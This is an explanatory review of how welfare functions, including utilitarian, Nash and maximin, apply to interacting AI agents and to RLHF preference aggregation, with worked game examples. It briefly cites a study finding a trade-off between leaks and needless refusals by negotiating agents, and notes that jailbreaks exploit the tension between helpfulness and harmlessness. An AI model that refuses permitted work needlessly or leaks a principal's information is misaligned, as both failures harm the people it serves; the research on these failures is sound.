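# Collective welfare as an objective for interacting AI agents when people dispute what welfare is

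## What it means to align interacting agents with collective welfare

An AI agent is software that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, by doing things such as booking a flight, answering email or negotiating a price. Agents that serve different principals have begun to deal with one another directly. One proposal for making those dealings go well is to train or judge the agents by collective welfare, meaning how well everyone does together. This requires a welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare levels of several individuals into one score or ranking of outcomes. For example, a family might rank films by how much its least enthusiastic member would like each one. People disagree about which rule to use, whose welfare to include, and what counts as welfare.

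### One principal, then two

This disagreement doesn't arise when one agent serves one principal. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which each available action has a utility for the principal and the agent takes the action with the highest utility. It may be hard to find out what the traveller wants or to find the right flight, but the agent never has to weigh one person's interests against another's.

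Suppose two colleagues share a scheduling assistant. A nine o'clock meeting suits the first perfectly but makes the second miss the school run, while three o'clock is tolerable for both. "Do what is best for the principal" now has two answers, and knowing more about what each colleague wants will not by itself settle which to choose. Yang and colleagues multiply each user's utility by an externally set priority weight and add the results. In one of their tests, a chief executive orders a halt to new model development while an engineer asks the assistant to carry on, and the rule gives the higher authority absolute precedence. In another, which involves scheduling a meeting, all users have equal weight and the time must suit every required attendee. Both rules are sensible in an office, but neither follows from the utilities, and Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of aggregating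 preferences to future work. Even with the rules fixed in advance, the leading models among the 26 they tested often failed to keep a stable order of priority when users' aims conflicted.

Three rules for combining people's welfare recur throughout the literature. Utilitarian welfare is the sum (or average) of individual welfare levels, so a large gain to one person can outweigh small losses to many. Nash welfare is the product of what each person gains over what they would get without an agreement, so an outcome that leaves one person with no gain scores zero however well the others do. Maximin welfare is the welfare of the worst-off individual, and further gains to anyone else leave it unchanged. Suppose one colleague likes morning meetings and another has a school run in the morning. Maximin welfare would probably favor a time that avoids the school run, while the best time under utilitarian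 welfare would depend on how much the first colleague likes mornings.

### Two agents that each do their job

A shared assistant controls the whole outcome. The problem is harder when each principal has a separate agent, because the outcome then depends on what several agents do at once. Describing this case requires some terms from game theory.

A payoff is a number that represents how much a party prefers an outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that in the standard textbook treatment, the preference comes first and the number only represents it. A diner who would rather eat Thai than Italian might put 2 on Thai and 1 on Italian, but 20 and 1 would give the same order, so adding her numbers to another diner's gives a total that depends on which numbers were chosen. A mixed-motive setting is an interaction in which the parties' interests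 partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Such an outcome can be unfair. If two people each want as much cake as possible, any division that wastes none is Pareto-optimal, even one that gives almost all of it to one person.

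Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, offer a low-stakes case that puts these terms to work. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user cancel the rest later. Suppose Ruth and Karim each have such an assistant, and suppose the payoffs are as follows (the numbers are invented, with Ruth's first):

| | Karim's assistant books one table | Karim's assistant books everywhere |
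|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ruth's assistant books everywhere | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ruth's assistant gets her one more point by booking everywhere, whatever Karim's does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if his doesn't book everywhere, and 2 instead of 1 if it does. The same is true for Karim, so the only equilibrium is for both assistants to book everywhere, which gives each diner 2 when both could have had 3. Neither assistant has malfunctioned, and neither diner could have done better by switching to one that booked less. Hammond and colleagues draw the general conclusion, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that capable agents can produce a disastrous joint result even when each is faithful to its own principal.

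*Institutional AI* (2026) expresses the same structure mathematically. At the outcome with the highest total payoff, some party can gain by deviating, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. The paper attributes this to mixed-motive games in general, which is too broad. Two friends who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants are also in a mixed-motive game, yet both outcomes in which they meet are equilibria and Pareto-optimal. Their problem is choosing between the two. In the booking game, the sum, the minimum and the product of gains over the equilibrium payoffs are all higher at 3 and 3 than at 2 and 2, so it doesn't matter which of these welfare functions is used. For the friends, the choice of welfare function can decide who gets their preferred restaurant.

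Experiments with groups of language-model agents in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) give little reason to expect that better-informed agents would find their own way out of the booking game. Telling agents more about their peers tended to raise collective welfare in three games where individual behaviour already fitted the group's goal, but tended to lower it in three others. The starkest case was a public-goods game, in which each member decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everybody. Welfare there was highest when agents had no information about one another, because information about peers spread free-riding.

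Agents can produce bad joint results without any conflict of interest. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of an older model, GPT-3.5, on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. Together the two failed in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The training data were built to produce a clash, so we can infer little about real roads from the failure rate. Letting the ambulance through is the better outcome under any plausible welfare function, so nobody disputes what the agents should have done. Disputes over welfare functions arise in mixed-motive settings, mostly over the choice among outcomes that are each good for somebody.

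### How joint welfare became the goal of cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out to bring together decades of multi-agent research on topics such as negotiation, auctions and resource management. They called the combined field cooperative AI, and its purpose was to help individuals, "humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They were partly motivated by dissatisfaction with AI research's focus on games of pure conflict, such as chess, go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are rare. Of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Yet by the group's rough keyword count, 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward)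 papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

They also distinguished their project from aligning a single system. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which an agent must do what its principal intends. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that all have a claim. For a self-driving car, taking its passenger where she wants to go is a vertical problem. Crossing three lanes of other people's cars is a horizontal one, since the car behind may make room only if it can rely on the first car to keep moving.

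The agenda led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The foundation supports research on what it calls the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. In the introductory post *Cooperative AI*, one of its staff says they found the field's definitions contradictory and settles on this one: an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of other agents.

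Under that definition, an agent's loyalty to its principal can conflict with the common good. Principals have good reason to want loyal agents, and they will soon abandon an agent that gives up too much of their interest for the common good. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) treats loyalty under pressure from a counterparty as the goal, and its tests of 13 leading models found a persistent trade-off between leaks and needless refusals.

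The post also concedes that deception and extortion require the same skills as cooperation, such as understanding others, communicating with them and making credible promises. Researchers therefore look at what an agent tends to do, its dispositions, as well as its skills. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists helping strangers and returning help among the dispositions worth building into AI systems.

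Dafoe and colleagues wrote that, for any given situation and set of agents, the problem of improving joint welfare is "relatively well defined and unambiguous". That holds as long as an improvement means a change from which everybody gains, like the move from 2 and 2 to 3 and 3 in the booking game. Hammond and colleagues use a similar standard to define failure in their 2025 report. They count as "conflict" any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that is not Pareto-optimal. This test requires no welfare function, but it is very permissive. If Ruth's assistant books everywhere while Karim's books one table, the result is 4 and 1, which is Pareto-optimal and therefore doesn't count as a failure. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong there needs a rule for comparing Ruth's gain with Karim's loss. Hammond and colleagues also use "welfare" to mean an aggregate measure of how far a group of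 agents achieve their respective objectives, and they warn in a footnote that the idea of always being able to identify the "right" equilibrium is contentious.

### Three places where a welfare function enters

Researchers who adopt a welfare function use it in one of three ways, and the same function can have quite different effects in each.

Collective welfare can serve as a training reward, the number a learning system tries to increase. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a chat between a user and a language model as a game. A vague question met by a direct answer is worth 1 to each side, while a detailed question met by a fuller answer is worth 3. The researchers reward the model with the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the model's own, which resembles Nash welfare without the no-agreement baseline. They prefer it to a sum because it falls to zero if either side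 gets nothing. Their small trained model scored 7.2 per cent higher on social welfare than the models they compared it with, and 10.5 per cent higher on kinds of question outside its training. Those figures use the researchers' own definition of welfare, in which 40 per cent of the model's share depends on the format and quality of its game-theoretic reasoning, which is hardly welfare in the ordinary sense. An 11.3 per cent rise in satisfaction among human users is better evidence of a benefit.

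*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects to rewarding every agent for the group's result because a shared objective removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem. Agents trained this way learn to coordinate, but none of them can gain by defecting. Existing tests, such as Melting Pot for agents trained by reinforcement learning and the Concordia Contest for language-model agents, examine how agents behave when they can gain by defecting. The paper proposes training agents in such mixed-motive settings too.

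Researchers can also use a welfare function to compare agents, whatever those agents were trained on. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) divides the total value that negotiating agents achieve by the highest total available, which is utilitarian welfare expressed as a fraction. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses a different measure for each game and classes a broken promise as prosocial or antisocial according to whether the measure rises or falls. The measure is total contributions in the public-goods game, and the lowest individual effort in a game where the group's reward depends on that effort. In a game about going to a bar that is pleasant only when at most half the town turns up, the measure is 1 if the bar is not overcrowded and 0 if it is. An empty bar therefore scores the same as a half-full one, so an agent that breaks a promise to go by staying home can never lower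 the score.

Counting cooperative acts does not avoid the difficulty of defining welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) defines welfare as the population's total payoff minus what an institution spends on incentives. It shows mathematically that the incentives that produce the most cooperation do not, in general, produce the most welfare, because persuading the last few individuals to cooperate can cost more than their cooperation contributes.

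The remaining use is as a rule for an AI system that allocates resources among others. Such a system sets the division itself, as a planner would, so the trap of the booking game disappears and the outcome depends directly on the choice of rule. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) has one agent act for several principals, some more patient than others, and maximise the sum of their payoffs over time. The paper calls this objective robust because it can accommodate any weighted sum, though that leaves out the product and the minimum. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has language models hand out tasks to other agents and scores each model by multiplying the return on investment by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal. A model scores badly if it gives every task to the most capable worker or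 divides the tasks equally among incompetent ones. The Gini coefficient here measures inequality in the number of tasks received, which may not be what the recipients care about.

These works all refer to social or collective welfare, but they define it variously as a sum, a geometric mean, a minimum, a yes-or-no threshold, and a product of efficiency and equality. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey methods that combine the preferences of conflicting groups and observe that their behaviour "depends strongly on the chosen welfare function". This raises the questions of what behaviour each definition rewards and whether aggregate welfare is a reasonable target at all when the groups concerned dispute the definition. The two questions are hard to separate because a group can hardly accept or reject a welfare function without knowing how agents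 will treat its members under it.

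## What is counted as welfare, and whose welfare is counted

Calculating collective welfare as a sum, a product or a minimum requires a welfare number for each individual, and somebody has to decide where those numbers come from and who gets one. Baum (2020), discussing the proposal that AI systems should act on society's aggregate ethical views, divides the decisions into standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that society has no single aggregate view, so designers have to make all three decisions themselves before the system runs.

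The same division applies to welfare. Suppose a town wants to know whether a new bus route would leave people better off. It has to decide whether commuters from the next town count, whether to look at journey times or at passengers' satisfaction, and whether to add up the results or look only at whoever does worst. The first two decisions can change the answer as much as the third.

### What the number measures

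Philosophers have three main families of theory about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. Preference theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The theories agree about most ordinary cases, but if a woman who has always wanted to run a marathon is miserable throughout the race, she does well according to preference theorists and badly according to hedonists. AI researchers rarely choose among these theories openly. They use a number they can collect, which usually fits one theory better than the others.

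In experiments with AI agents, the most convenient measure of welfare is the score in a game, because researchers write the payoffs themselves and so know everybody's "welfare" exactly. But this measure omits everything outside the payoff table, such as the money restaurant owners lose on every cancelled table in the booking game. A score can also poorly reflect what people care about. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing systems that use biased historical arrest data. A police department might be happy with such a system's score while residents of a heavily policed district reject the score itself, and LaCroix notes that the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system.

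Resources are easier to observe than welfare, but the same resource benefits some people more than others. A food bank that gives every household one parcel treats a pensioner living alone and a family of six equally if only parcels are counted, but the family could fairly object. The allocation benchmark in the previous section counted tasks received, which has the further problem that a task may be income to one worker and a burden to another.

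Developers of language models mostly rely on people's choices about which of two outputs is better. This suits preference theories, but a choice doesn't reveal how much the person cares, and it may not concern the person's own life. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate individual welfare from people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, language-model replies and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident). When someone chooses which of two patients should get a kidney, her "welfare" in this calculation is the extent to which the system follows her moral opinion, and the patients' own welfare isn't counted. One could defend that as democratic, but a patient on the waiting list might reasonably object that it counts the wrong people's welfare.

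Asking people how satisfied they are comes closer to hedonism. But someone used to terrible service may be delighted with mediocre service, and people may rate a flattering answer above one that points out a mistake in their tax return. One person's 7 out of 10 also may not mean the same as another's.

People can also judge an output by the standard of a role, such as customer or citizen. Suppose Dana's navigation assistant saves her four minutes by sending her down a narrow street past a primary school. As a customer, she rates the route highly because she wanted the fastest one. If the council asks her, as a citizen, how navigation assistants should direct traffic through the town, she rates the same route badly. Whoever writes the question picks the standard, so her answers can differ without her changing her mind. The company that sells the assistant will probably want to ask people as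 customers, while the parents at the school will want to ask them as citizens.

One training dataset mixes standards in a similar way, although the difference comes from the instructions given to raters, not from one person's roles. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain that raters for one part of the data had to prefer helpful and honest replies, while raters for the other part had to prefer replies that did not go along with harmful requests. A model trained on the combined data has no record of which standard was used for each label. The researchers use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. They estimate a spread of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score, so that a wide spread signals a conflict between standards. When they penalised replies with a wide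 spread, their model became much less likely to favour the replies that jailbreaks aim for. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a system's safeguards, and many work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness.) Someone still has to decide which standard should take priority when the method detects a conflict.

### Whose number to include

An agent's principal is the obvious candidate for standing, but it is often unclear who the principal is. LaCroix lists developers, users, regulators and affected stakeholders among the people whose values may conflict, and notes that a system can be transparent and perform well while serving one of these groups at the expense of the others. A shopper who chats with a store's assistant is the user, but the assistant works for the store. The families on Dana's shortcut are neither users nor principals, but the choices Dana's assistant makes affect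 them every morning.

In practice, the people whose welfare is counted are often those who are easy to ask. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most customers but seriously harms the students who need the money to attend college. Some low-income students are customers and can at least give feedback, but those who never signed up have no influence on the chatbot.

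Future people cannot give feedback, so someone else has to estimate their interests. Present choices also affect how many of them there will be. Total and average welfare always rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, but they can disagree when it varies. Ten people at a welfare level of 5 have a total of 50 and an average of 5, while twenty people at a level of 3 have a total of 60 and an average of 3, so "utilitarian welfare" could favor either outcome, depending on whether it means the total or the average.

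People disagree about whether AI systems should have standing. GTAlign already includes the model's own welfare in its formula, though this seems to be a modelling device and not a claim that the model can suffer. LaCroix holds that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only objectives that people have programmed. If that is right, there seems to be nothing to count, at least on a preference theory. If it is wrong, the ease of copying software creates a practical problem, because a rule that counts every copy equally would give the most influence to whoever runs the most copies.

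Standing also comes in degrees, because a welfare function can give some people more weight than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify their use of weighted sums with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a social ranking obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, and treats two outcomes as equally good whenever every individual does, then it can be represented by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use equal weights for each "party", which may be one person or a whole stakeholder group, so each person's weight depends on how people are grouped. If a residents' association with ten members is one party and ten thousand drivers are another, each resident has a thousand times the weight of each driver. Zhong and colleagues say that they take the parties,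 their weights and the admissibility of their preferences as given.

### What happens when developers pool comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn people's judgements into a language model's behaviour. Developers who use it decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and how to combine them, even if they never discuss these decisions.

The process starts with raters, who compare two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers then pool the comparisons, usually without tracking who made which. By this point they have settled measurement (welfare is whatever makes people choose one reply over another) and standing (the raters count, each in proportion to the number of comparisons they made).

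The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, says that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two replies have equal scores, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either one. A reply that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best predict the raters' choices, on the assumption that all raters share one set of scores and differ only through random noise. The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

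Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies in exactly the order of their Borda counts, even though nobody in the process picks a voting rule. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that the voter places lower. Dividing a candidate's total by the number of voters and the number of rivals gives its average win rate, which is the average share of voters who prefer it to a rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. When the fit is as good as possible, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking replies by score gives the same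 order as ranking them by Borda count.

This can differ from utilitarian welfare. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer reply A to reply B by 2 units of welfare, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 5 units. Averaged over everybody, A's supporters gain 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units if A is chosen, and B's supporters gain 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 units if B is chosen, so the utilitarian choice is B.

Now suppose each person chooses with the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula describes. A supporter of A picks A about 88 per cent of the time, and a supporter of B picks A about 0.7 per cent of the time. The pooled share for A is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 53 per cent, so the reward model puts A ahead. The supporters of B care two and a half times as much, but this hardly shows in their choices, because someone with a 2-unit preference already picks their favourite 88 per cent of the time and a 5-unit preference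 raises that only to 99 per cent. The imaginary students who needed the Pell Grant were in this position.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the 53 per cent could equally come from a population in which everybody mildly prefers A, by about 0.12 units. In that population, A is the utilitarian choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless the probability of choosing a reply rises linearly with the strength of preference, two populations can give identical win rates and have different welfare-maximising replies.

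The last stage of training can make the disagreement harder to see. In the example, the reward model's scores for A and B differ by only 0.12. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either reply, gentle optimisation towards high scores might lead it to give A 53 per cent of the time. Optimisation twenty times as strong would raise that to about 92 per cent. Some developers also replace the raters' answers with the majority answer before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to one that ranks replies by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, so a 53 to 47 split has the same effect as a unanimous vote.

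The Borda count tends to favour replies that many people find acceptable over replies that divide them, but it doesn't reliably find a compromise. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half the population values replies A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so chance may decide the outcome, and half the people may get nothing. Maximin and Nash welfare both pick B, which gives everyone ½, but calculating them requires first working out that there are two groups.

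A reply's Borda count also depends on which other replies are on the list. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, and the developers add a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The paraphrase also loses to A by 60 to 40, and everybody prefers the original B to it. A's average win rate is still 60 per cent, but B's rises from 40 to 70, the average of 40 and 100. B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This is a realistic problem because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, but developers then have to decide how similar replies must be to count as near-copies.

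These results assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models calculate all their scores from one shared set of parameters. The survey by Halpern and colleagues includes a proof that such a model can rank one reply above another that every rater prefers. The proof covers simple linear models and relies on specially built cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it means the actual aggregation rule may be worse than a Borda count.

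How much welfare a developer could lose this way depends on how closely people's choices follow their preferences, which theorists represent with a number η (eta). Individual welfare runs from 0 to 1, and when η is high, even a small difference in welfare makes the choice nearly certain. Halpern and colleagues report that the best possible reply can provide roughly η times as much welfare as the one that ordinary reward learning picks, and perhaps more. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio much lower than half of η. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to at least match any rival in head-to-head comparisons, does guarantee a ratio of about half of η. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare.) These are worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller.

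If a population splits evenly between two replies, one comparison per person can't distinguish strong opposing camps from general indifference. Asking each person for a second, related comparison can help a lot, because members of a camp will tend to give consistent answers, while indifferent people will answer more or less at random. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of rater and to optimise any welfare function. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

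Baum and Slavkovik (a different Baum) conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that combining people's views does not remove the need to weigh moral considerations against one another but "merely relocates it---often opaquely". That seems right for RLHF. The developers of the college chatbot never decided that low-income students should matter less, but their choices about whom to ask and what to record had that effect.

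### Choosing the welfare function openly

Several research groups have tried to separate learning what people want from deciding how to combine their preferences. Zhong and colleagues record which party made each comparison, estimate a separate reward function for each party, and then apply a welfare function. To avoid relying on overly favourable estimates, they evaluate each possible policy using the least favourable rewards consistent with the data.

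They prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is proportional to

√[ (r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n ],

where n is the number of comparisons per party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features that describe a reply, r is the smaller number of underlying dimensions on which the parties differ, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. More parties also help with the second term, because all of them provide information about the shared dimensions.

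The same expression holds for utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare, so the proof gives no reason to expect maximin to need far more data, even though it depends entirely on one party. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social criterion rather than the difficulty of learning, which makes the choice mainly normative. The three may still differ in difficulty, because the expression is only an upper limit and is multiplied by a factor that reflects how well the data cover the best policy, which may differ between welfare functions. The proof also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and the Nash result depends on where one sets the zero point for rewards, which cannot be determined from comparisons.

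In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others, so pooling all the comparisons gave them twice the influence. Zhong and colleagues also tried pooling with equal total weight for each party, which fixed that imbalance. A large shortfall in Nash welfare remained however many comparisons they added, because a single reward model could not represent the three clusters' different preferences.

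Wojtowicz and colleagues use people's estimated preferences to assess how a system's choices affect each person. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. The system's "impact" is how much more or less of each feature it provides, on average, than a coin toss between the available replies would. Suppose replies differ only in brevity and warmth, and the system provides 0.2 more units of brevity and 0.1 fewer units of warmth than the coin toss. Someone who values brevity at 3 per unit and warmth at 1 has a welfare of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who values brevity at −1 and warmth at 4 has a welfare of −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, and would be better off with the coin toss.

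Welfare calculated this way is linear in the impact, which makes it easy to maximise a weighted sum and to add conditions such as "nobody may do worse than the coin". The researchers show that such a condition is equivalent to giving extra weight to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested the approach on the preferences of 2,387 people over language-model replies. Both the utilitarian optimum and pooled RLHF left some people worse off than the coin. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. Utilitarians and supporters of maximin dispute whether such losses are acceptable. The calculation described replies with only 15 features, and the researchers don't claim that 15 is enough, so some people may have suffered losses that the features did not capture.

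Welfare functions can also guide how developers collect feedback. Human labels are expensive, and developers increasingly use AI systems to predict what people would say, but these predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating a limited number of human labels where they most increase a welfare function. It defines a person's "utility" as how accurately the training labels represent their preferences, so utility here measures representation rather than wellbeing.

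Their method ranks possible questions by the product of the expected improvement in accuracy, the person's fixed weight, and a factor that grows as the person's current accuracy falls. With the settings in their main experiment, someone with a utility of 0.6 gets about 4.2 times the priority of someone with 0.9, other things being equal. If the second person belongs to a group with double weight, the ratio drops to about 2.1. The designer can therefore favour an important group without completely neglecting people the AI system understands badly. For instance, an educational assistant might give more weight to students who like guided questions than to those who want quick answers.

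With true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons, the method closed 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy gap between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. This is encouraging but doesn't yet show that the approach works with people, because the preferences were synthetic, the researchers simulated buying labels by revealing answers they already had, and they picked the favoured group at random.

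### The incentive to misreport

If feedback determines how a system behaves, people may give dishonest feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw this conclusion from the link with the Borda count, which voters can manipulate by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below options they like less.

Suppose 51 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B and 49 per cent prefer B, while everyone puts C, a useless reply, last. The supporters of B can make B win by pretending that they like C better than A. The table shows each reply's average win rate in per cent.

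| | Everyone is honest | B's supporters rank A last | Each camp ranks its rival last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.5 | 51 | 51 |
| B | 74.5 | 74.5 | 49 |
| C | 0 | 24.5 | 50 |

If both camps play this game, A wins again, but the useless reply comes second and is only one point behind.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find, seemingly to the contrary, that pooled RLHF is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, provided that raters choose without noise and the system faces the same kinds of questions in use as in training. The two results assume different things about how the system uses its scores. In the Borda example, the system always gives the reply with the highest score, so a lie about A and C can change the outcome between A and B. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system chooses between two replies at random, with probabilities fitted to the raters' answers. On average,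 it then acts as if it picked a rater at random and followed that rater's choice. A supporter of B who claims to prefer C to A only makes the system more likely to give C when it should have given A. The assumption in the Borda example is probably closer to practice, since developers usually train models to strongly favour high-scoring replies.

Following a randomly chosen person can also lower total welfare. In the example with A and B, where 60 per cent prefer A by 2 units and 40 per cent prefer B by 5, the system would choose A 60 per cent of the time, which produces less total welfare than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such a rule can be arbitrarily large when a majority has weak preferences and a minority has strong opposing ones. The loss was limited in their four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about the direction of their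 preferences and differed in strength, and the researchers found no extreme clashes of the kind the proof relies on.

An explicit welfare function doesn't remove the incentive to give dishonest feedback. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback and acknowledge later work showing that people can manipulate methods like theirs. Maximin seems especially exposed, because it gives all the weight to whichever party appears to be worst off. Floors on individual welfare have a similar weakness, because they give extra weight to anyone who appears to be at risk of falling below them.

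People can also manipulate who has standing. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum discusses attempts to change the society whose values a system aggregates, with fertility policy and genocide as the extreme cases. With a chatbot, someone could do this just by recruiting more raters likely to favor the result they want. Baum adds that some manipulation may be good, and that we need ethics to tell which. For example, a charity that signed up thousands of low-income students to rate the college chatbot would be deliberately changing the result, but many people would consider the new result fairer.

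## How welfare functions rank the same outcomes differently

Even when people agree on whose welfare to count and how to measure it, they can disagree about which outcome is best, because welfare functions can rank the same numbers differently. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show this with a small game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose Ruth and Karim, the two diners from the booking game, want to go to a concert together, and each has an assistant that buys one ticket. The payoffs are as follows, with Ruth's first:

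| | Karim's assistant picks Bach | Karim's assistant picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ruth's assistant picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both outcomes in which they meet are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but Ruth does better at Bach and Karim does better at Stravinsky. This makes the game a bargaining problem, a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have opposed preferences. If they don't agree, they get 0 each, and game theorists call this pair of payoffs the disagreement point. Ruth and Karim can also toss a coin that both assistants see and go together to whichever concert it selects. Ruth's expected payoff is then 3 and Karim's is 1.5.

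### Five rules applied to one game

In these formulas, x and y are Ruth's and Karim's payoffs, which equal their gains here because the disagreement point is zero.

| Welfare function | Formula | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | x + y | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Maximin | the smaller of x and y | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Nash | Ruth's gain × Karim's gain | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
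| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smaller of the two gains, each as a share of the most that person could gain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Inequality-averse, with b = 0.5 | x + y − b × (gap between x and y) | 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 |

Utilitarian welfare selects Bach, because Ruth gains 2 points and Karim loses only 1 in moving there from Stravinsky. Maximin selects Stravinsky, where both get 2, because Karim gets only 1 at Bach. Nash welfare ranks the two concerts equally and the coin above both. If q is the chance of Bach, Ruth's expected payoff is 2 + 2q and Karim's is 2 − q. Their product is 4 + 2q − 2q², which is highest when q is one half.

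The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same share of their maximum possible gain and makes that share as large as possible. Ruth could gain at most 4 and Karim at most 2, and the fair coin gives each of them 75 per cent of that maximum. Nash welfare leads to the same choice here, but the two methods differ in some games.

Under inequality-averse welfare, the ranking depends on the penalty rate b. Bach scores 5 − 3b and Stravinsky scores 4, so the choice switches from Bach to Stravinsky when b rises above one third. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes a modified sum of this general kind, extending a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt.

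Reasonable welfare functions do rule out some outcomes. In a more lopsided version of the game, Stastny and colleagues suppose that one equilibrium gives the two people payoffs of 15 and 10, and the other gives them 1 and 11. A welfare function is impartial if swapping people's payoffs leaves the score unchanged, so it must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1). Both people do better at (15, 10) than at (11, 1), so any impartial function that rises when everybody gains ranks (15, 10) above (1, 11). Karim's assistant could not use such a function to justify holding out for his one extra point.

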